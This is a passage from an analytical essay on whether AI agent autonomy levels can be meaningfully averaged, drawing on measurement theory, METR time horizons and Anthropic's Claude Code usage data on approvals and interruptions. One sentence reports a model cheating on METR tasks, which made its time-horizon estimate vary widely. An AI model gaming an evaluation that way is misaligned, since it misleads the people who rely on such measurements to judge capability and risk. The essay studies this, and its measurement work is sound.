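Comparisons of size were much less reliable than comparisons of direction. Nine of the studies estimated how unemployment and income each relate to life satisfaction. Researchers use the ratio of the two estimates to calculate how much extra income would make up for losing a job. On mildly uneven scales, the average ratio ranged from about 2 to about 5. Because these studies use the logarithm of income, a ratio of 2 means that income would have to be about 7 times as high to compensate, and a ratio of 5 means about 148 times as high.

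In a single American survey of 1.2 million people, the range was narrower. Assuming equal steps on the scale, the compensation for unemployment was about $226,000 a year at the median income of $54,000. Allowing an unevenness of up to 0.20 gives a range of about $187,000 to $312,000. The survey data can't establish which figure is right, but no recoding can make unemployment appear beneficial.

Similarly, even if the steps between autonomy levels are only mildly unequal, the claim that the average level is rising twice as fast as last year is much less reliable than the claim that it is higher than last year.

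Evidence from behaviour also suggests that the steps on survey scales are nearly equal. According to Kaiser and Lepinteur, Kaiser and Andrew Oswald showed in 2022 that people's satisfaction with their job, home or health predicts later decisions to quit in a near-linear way, so each point on the scale corresponds to roughly the same change in quitting. This is good evidence that the numbers contain more information than rank order. It doesn't prove that the steps in satisfaction itself are equal, because the chance of quitting might not rise evenly with dissatisfaction. This uncertainty doesn't matter if the aim is only to predict quitting.

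### Whether autonomy ladders resemble survey scales

All of this evidence comes from surveys and psychology, where people rate their own lives, bodies and opinions, and not from ratings of AI agents. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, complains that AI evaluation rarely engages with modern measurement theory, so it may be some time before anyone tests how much averaging distorts autonomy ratings.

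By Kaiser and Lepinteur's figures, autonomy levels are safe to average when the steps between levels are only mildly unequal, the groups being compared have similar spreads, and the gap between the groups is wide. For autonomy ladders, there are reasons to doubt each condition.

The most obvious difference between autonomy ladders and survey scales is the spacing of their steps. Survey respondents choose a number on a familiar scale, and many of them intend equal gaps, whereas each level of a ladder describes a particular power that the user keeps or loses. On the ladder of Feng and colleagues, the step from Level 4 to Level 5 removes the user's last chance to approve or refuse a consequential action. On OWASP's autonomy factor, the upper step goes from acting alone in a sandbox to acting alone in production. Somebody worried about irreversible damage could easily consider such a step five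 times as large as the others, which is an unevenness of 0.5. Almost no survey respondent spaced the answers that unevenly, so the reassuring results for published papers don't extend to autonomy ladders.

People can reasonably disagree about which step is largest. Someone who cares about saving the user's time might choose one near the bottom, where the agent first takes over part of the work. Survey respondents differ in which steps on a scale they treat as larger, so some of the unevenness may cancel out across a large sample. But a step on an autonomy ladder that is too large for the purpose at hand is too large for every agent, so adding more agents does not cancel it out.

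Groups of agents may also differ more in spread than groups of people do. One company might run only coding assistants at Level 3, while another runs simple chatbots alongside scripts that nobody watches. Their averages could be close, and a modest change in how the levels are numbered would then determine which is higher.

Having fewer levels doesn't always make recoding riskier. With only two levels, the average depends only on the share at the upper one, so no renumbering that keeps their order can reverse a comparison. The drawback of a short scale is that agents with quite different amounts of autonomy share a level, which caused the false alarm in the table of groups W to Z. The unevenness index also means different things on long and short scales. A value of 0.17 could describe an eleven-point scale on which one step is three times as large as each of the others, or a five-point scale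 on which one step is 1.8 times as large.

Even mild unevenness affects some of the published scores. OWASP's ratings have three levels, so an unevenness of up to 0.2 could put the middle rating anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of at 0.5. Shifting it within that range can move the memory manipulation example from High to Critical and make cascading failures and identity impersonation swap places in the ranking. The other band changes in OWASP's ten examples occur only when the unevenness exceeds 0.3.

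The small rise in average autonomy that Anthropic reported for Claude.ai users is a harder case. Its $p$-value was below 0.001, which was a sign of a robust result in Kaiser and Lepinteur's collection. But they also found that among equally significant results, those from larger samples were somewhat easier to reverse, and Anthropic's sample was huge. If the share of conversations at or above level 2 rose by 5 points and the share at level 5 fell by 2 points, an unevenness of 0.17 would cancel the rise in the average. That is the average unevenness among survey respondents.

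When the step to the top level is far larger than the others, an average mostly reflects the share of agents at that level. Suppose one department has ten agents at Level 3, and another has nine at Level 2 and one at Level 5. With the published level numbers, their averages are 3.0 and 2.3. If the step from Level 4 to Level 5 is eight times as large as each of the others, the averages are equal. A manager who thinks one unattended agent matters that much would do better to count the agents at Level 5.

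## How distances between autonomy levels could be established

If the distances between autonomy levels were known, averaging the levels would be as meaningful as averaging temperatures. Researchers in other fields have faced the same problem with loudness, exam questions and attitudes. One solution is to have people rank combinations of two attributes, and another is to infer the distances from disagreements between raters. A more direct solution is to replace the levels with a quantity that already has a unit, such as time in minutes. Nobody seems to have tried the first two on autonomy levels, so the judgements and ratings in the examples below are hypothetical.

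### Ranking combinations of autonomy and access

The British committee that Stevens was answering issued its final report in 1940. According to Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, a majority declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible because psychologists had no operation like putting two weights in the same pan of a balance. The economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, and then Duncan Luce and John Tukey in 1964, showed how to achieve fundamental measurement without such an operation. Their method, additive conjoint measurement, starts from a ranking of combinations of two attributes. Perrier wants a future measurement theory of AI to rest partly on this tradition.

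Suppose judges rank agents by risk, and each agent combines an autonomy level $a$ with a level of access $p$. Write $(a,p) \succsim (b,q)$ for "the first agent is at least as risky as the second". The method looks for numbers $f$ for the autonomy levels and $g$ for the access levels such that

$$(a,p) \succsim (b,q) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad f(a) + g(p) \ge f(b) + g(q).$$

If such numbers exist, the differences between the values of $f$ are candidates for the distances between autonomy levels. Here is one possible ranking, from 1 (least risky) to 9 (most risky), for the top three roles on the ladder of Feng and colleagues:

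| Role of the user | Agent reads files | Agent edits files | Agent makes payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant (Level 3) | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Approver (Level 4) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Observer (Level 5) | 5 | 7 | 9 |

This ranking has to pass two tests. *Independence* requires the roles to keep the same order whatever the agent can access, and the levels of access to keep the same order whatever the role. It holds here because the ranks rise down every column and along every row.

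Independence can easily fail. Judges might think the user's role doesn't matter when an agent can only read a harmless file but matters a lot when it can make payments. Likewise, in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy table, the environment makes no difference for agents that only observe. Designers can drop the level that causes the failure, but then they learn nothing about its distance from the others.

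The other test, *double cancellation*, checks whether comparisons between steps remain consistent when the steps are combined. In the table, an approver's agent that reads files (2) is less risky than a consultant's agent that edits them (3), so going from consultant to approver adds less risk than going from reading to editing. An observer's agent that edits files (7) is less risky than an approver's agent that makes payments (8), so going from approver to observer adds less risk than going from editing to payments. Going from consultant to observer should therefore add less risk than going from reading to payments. This means an observer's agent that reads files (5) should rank below a consultant's agent that makes payments (6), and it does.

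In symbols, with initials for the roles and for reading, editing and payments, the two comparisons are

$$f(A) + g(R) < f(C) + g(E), \qquad f(O) + g(E) < f(A) + g(P).$$

Adding them and cancelling $f(A)$ and $g(E)$, which appear on both sides, leaves $f(O) + g(R) < f(C) + g(P)$.

Now suppose the judges swap the agents ranked 5 and 6 and change nothing else.

| Role of the user | Agent reads files | Agent edits files | Agent makes payments |
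|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant (Level 3) | 1 | 3 | **5** |
| Approver (Level 4) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Observer (Level 5) | **6** | 7 | 9 |

Independence still holds, because the ranking still rises along every row and column. The two comparisons that led to the conclusion are also unchanged, but the conclusion is now false. No numbers $f$ and $g$ can reproduce this ranking, so it has no additive spacing.

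Passing double cancellation is much weaker evidence than failing it. If more autonomy and more access always add risk, there are 42 ways to rank nine combinations without ties, and 36 of them pass. A random ranking within those limits would therefore pass six times out of seven. Larger tables are harder to pass by luck, but they also require checking longer cancellation conditions, so it is simpler to have a computer search for numbers that satisfy all the inequalities at once.

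### From a ranking to an interval scale

The first table fits the values 0, 2 and 7 for the three roles with 0, 3 and 9 for access, but it also fits 0, 2 and 42 with 0, 4 and 45. The step from approver to observer is 2.5 times the step below it in the first solution and 20 times in the second. The upper step is larger in every solution, because the step from reading to editing is larger than the lower step and smaller than the upper one. The judgments therefore establish the order of the two steps but not the size of either.

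Exact ties help because they give equations instead of inequalities. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* studies when a finite table determines the scale completely, apart from its zero and unit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy table does so if the column for agents that only observe is left out, because its ties force every step of environment and every step of impact to be equal. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wrote those ties into the table themselves. If experts who had never seen the table produced the same ties, that would be evidence for equal steps, at least as contributions to efficacy.

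Usually one of the attributes has to be fine-grained. Suppose access is now a spending limit in dollars, and a judge answers three questions:

1. Which limit makes a consultant's agent as risky as an approver's agent with a limit of $400? The judge says $1,000.
2. Which limit makes a consultant's agent as risky as an approver's agent with a limit of $1,000? The judge says $2,300.
3. Which limit makes an approver's agent as risky as an observer's agent with a limit of $400? The judge says $2,300.

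According to the first two answers, raising the limit from $400 to $1,000 adds as much risk as going from consultant to approver, and so does raising it from $1,000 to $2,300. According to the third, going from approver to observer adds as much risk as both increases together. The upper step is therefore twice the lower one, and the three roles sit at 0, 1 and 3. These numbers form an interval scale because only their zero and unit are arbitrary. If the last answer had fallen between $1,000 and $2,300, the judge could have laid several approver-to-observer steps end to end and counted how many of the smaller steps they covered.

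Narens and Luce give conditions that guarantee this construction works. The judgements must form a single order and satisfy independence and the Thomsen condition, the version of double cancellation for ties. Matches of the kind the judge gave must exist (solvability), which a second five-level ladder would rarely allow. Enough equal steps must also exceed any gap (the Archimedean condition). Psychologists have carried out similar constructions for loudness. Narens and Luce cite Levelt, Riemersma and Bunt (1972) and Falmagne (1976).

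The resulting distances show how much each level contributes to risk, as these judges see it. If the same people ranked the same agents by how much time they save, the step from approver to observer might be tiny. There is no reason to expect the same spacing for every purpose, and neither the risk ranking nor the time-saved ranking gives the spacing of autonomy itself.

An additive scale does not determine the distances between levels, because any ranking that fits a sum also fits a product. We can raise 2 to the power of each number and multiply the results instead of adding. The roles at 0, 1 and 3 then become 1, 2 and 8, and the upper step is six times the lower one rather than twice. Narens and Luce treat the two versions as equivalent, and point out that physicists usually prefer the product and social scientists the sum. But the choice can change which of two fleets has the higher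 average level.

One more judgement could settle the spacing. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility derives an interval scale from choices between gambles. The judge could compare an approver's agent with a lottery that yields an observer's agent with probability $x$ and a consultant's agent otherwise, all at the same spending limit. If the two seem equally bad when $x$ is 1/3, then 0, 1 and 3 are correctly spaced values for consultant, approver and observer when averaging. If they seem equally bad when $x$ is 1/7, the values are 1, 2 and 8. People are not very consistent about gambles, so the answers would need checking, but this question bears directly on averages.

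### Estimating the distances from raters' disagreements

The ordered-probit model, which Liddell and Kruschke recommend for survey answers, needs only ratings. It assumes that each agent $i$ has a position $\theta_i$ on a continuous line of autonomy. A rater perceives that position with some random error and reports the level whose band the perceived value falls in. The boundaries between bands are the cutpoints $\tau_1$ to $\tau_4$. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that a rater puts the agent at level $k$ or below is

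$$P(Y_i \le k) = \Phi(\tau_k - \theta_i),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the bell curve that lies below $x$.

Suppose 100 raters grade one agent, and 10 choose Level 1, 20 choose Level 2, 40 choose Level 3, 20 choose Level 4 and 10 choose Level 5. The line has no natural starting point, so we can place this agent at zero. Ten per cent of a standard bell curve lies below −1.28, so the cutpoint between Levels 1 and 2 must be there. We find the other cutpoints the same way. The last column uses a lopsided error curve, the exponential distribution, instead of the bell curve.

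| Boundary | Ratings below it | Cutpoint with a bell curve | Cutpoint with an exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 10% | −1.28 | 0.11 |
| Levels 2 and 3 | 30% | −0.52 | 0.36 |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 70% | 0.52 | 1.20 |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 90% | 1.28 | 2.30 |

With the bell curve, Levels 2 and 4 are each 0.76 wide. With the exponential curve, Level 4 is more than four times as wide as Level 2. Both curves fit the same ratings perfectly.

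The psychologist Joel Michell has objected for decades that the modeller gets the spacing between levels from an assumed distribution, without testing whether the attribute is a quantity at all. Michell thinks psychologists should use additive conjoint measurement instead. *Measurement Theory*, a textbook chapter, contrasts his position with standard practice in the field.

Rating more agents would answer part of the objection. Suppose the raters also grade a more autonomous agent, and 39% of them put it at Level 5. The bell-curve model then predicts that about 25% will choose Level 3 and 29% Level 4, while the exponential model predicts that nobody will choose Level 3 and 61% will choose Level 4. The actual ratings could easily rule out one or both models.

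But a good fit would not settle the spacing, because the model also assumes that raters' errors are equally large all along the line, and this assumption sets the unit of distance. If we stretch the top of the line and let the errors there grow to match, the distances between cutpoints change but every predicted percentage stays the same.

Michell calls one consequence of this the Rasch paradox, after a simple model for exam answers. If raters never made errors, they would all give the same agent the same level, and the rating model would have nothing to estimate distances from. In practice, the cutpoints reflect how easily raters confuse one level with another. If Feng and colleagues rewrote their descriptions so that nobody mixed up a consultant with an approver, the estimated distance between the two would grow, even though the agents and their users behaved as before.

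The graded response model, which the psychologist Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, extends the idea to several ladders. The chance that agent $i$ reaches level $k$ or above on ladder $j$ is

$$P(Y_{ij} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_{jk})}}.$$

Here $b_{jk}$ is the position at which an agent has a 50% chance of reaching level $k$, and $a_j$ describes how sharply the ladder separates agents around that position. If a ladder has $a_j = 2$ and thresholds of 0 for Level 3 and 1 for Level 4, an agent at position 1 has an 88% chance of reaching Level 3 and a 50% chance of reaching Level 4. All the thresholds lie on one line, so the model would also provide the common scale that people assume when they calculate composite scores.

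The model assumes that a single underlying trait determines an agent's level on every ladder. That looks doubtful for agents like GPT-Academic and AutoTx, each of which outranks the other on some attribute. If many agents are like these two, the model will either fit badly or estimate whatever trait most of the ladders share.

The model also needs a lot of data. Presgraves uses seven dimensions with six levels each, so we would have to estimate five thresholds and one value of $a_j$ per dimension. That makes 42 unknowns, not counting the positions of the systems, and Presgraves's table has 42 ratings in each band.

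### Minutes in place of levels

Evaluators can avoid the question of how far apart the levels are by measuring something that already has a unit. The best-known example is METR's time horizon, roughly the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person, not by how long the AI runs.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR arrives at it. METR had software engineers attempt 228 tasks, typically about four attempts per task, and combined the times of the successful attempts with a geometric mean. For the 29% of tasks where this produced no usable time, it used an expert's value. It then ran each AI on the tasks several times and fitted a curve to the chance of success $p$ on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes:

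$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

The left side is zero when $p$ is one half, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. With $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 0.8$, that is 32 minutes. The 80% horizon on the same curve is shorter, about 10 minutes, because the AI has to be more reliable.

Minutes form a ratio scale, so a horizon of 60 minutes is twice one of 30 minutes, but the AI with the longer horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data for 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of about 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost evenly elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their difficulty scale is an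 interval scale, so "twice as difficult" has no meaning on it, even though every task has a time in minutes.

A time horizon also measures capability, which Feng and colleagues distinguish from autonomy. A five-hour horizon stays five hours whether the AI's user approves every command or never looks at the screen.

A well-defined unit does not guarantee a sound measurement. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The largest figure is over 23 times the smallest, and measuring in hours does not settle how to score those attempts.

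The horizons also depend on which people are timed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every variation, which makes sense because if all the human times are wrong by the same factor, so are all the horizons, and that is no worse than a change of unit.

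Some errors change the shape of the trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. It adds that the results are becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as models reach the limits of the task suite.

The time a task takes a person also leaves out much of what makes it hard for AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on how the company's own researchers use agents, estimates that agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a separate breakdown by kind of work, the success rate is 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents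 reach 80% success on real tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a generous adjustment to OpenAI's figures. Estimates for METR-style tasks, extrapolated from Epoch AI's index of capabilities, are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap may arise because human time depends on who is timed. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the field can be up to ten times faster.

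METR has been extending its tasks to deal with some of these problems. The full title of its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), ends with the words "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is easy to time a person on such work, but no curve can be fitted without an automatic way to decide whether the AI has succeeded.

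### How long agents run, and how often they ask

Time horizons come from tests, but developers can also time agents in actual use. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works on each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

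One of these figures could fairly be summarized as "autonomy has nearly doubled" and another as "autonomy hasn't changed." Companies have the same problem when they choose which level to report. Anthropic prefers the figure for the longest turns because those turns involve the most ambitious uses.

Anthropic calls turn length "an imperfect proxy for autonomy". If generating output took up all of a 45-minute turn, the company's faster mode, which generates output 2.5 times as fast, would cut the turn to 18 minutes, with the same work done and the user no more involved. Splitting work among several agents at once also shortens turns, while harder tasks lengthen them. Anthropic can't separate these effects. The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and brought in different kinds of work.

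Definitions of a turn also vary. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a company study of coding agents, defines a turn as everything between two human inputs. If clicking to approve a command counts as an input, an agent that often asks for approval will have shorter turns than it would if such clicks didn't count.

Counting approvals comes closer to what the autonomy scales describe, because Feng and colleagues' upper levels are largely about when the user has input. A measure such as approvals per hundred actions has a true zero and equal steps, but it depends on what counts as an action. An agent that asks once before running a script of fifty commands has the same approval rate as one that asks before every command if the script counts as one action, but a fiftieth of that rate if each command counts.

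Approvals are also only one way people keep control. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Over a similar period, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Experienced users therefore grant more autonomy when measured by approvals but less when measured by interruptions. Anthropic explains this by saying that they stop checking each step in advance and watch for trouble instead, which seems plausible. If so, a fall in approvals partly reflects a change in how people supervise.

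Even when only approvals are counted, a ratio scale does not determine whether one agent is "twice as autonomous" as another. Suppose one agent asks for approval 4 times in 100 actions and another asks 2 times. The second asks half as often and completes 50 actions per approval instead of 25, which is double. But it does 98% of its actions without approval instead of 96%, an increase of about 2%. All three measures have a true zero and rank the agents the same way.

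The ranking of two averages can then reverse, just as it does with levels. Suppose both agents in one fleet ask for approval once every 10 actions, while in another fleet one agent asks every 2 actions and the other every 30. The second fleet seems more autonomous by average actions per approval (16 against 10) but less autonomous by average approvals per hundred actions (about 27 against 10). A company that wants to know how many requests its staff will have to answer should use approvals per hundred actions, weighted by how much work each agent does. One that wants to know how far a typical agent gets before anybody looks should use actions per approval. Neither count can show which fleet has more autonomy until somebody specifies how autonomy grows as approvals become rarer.
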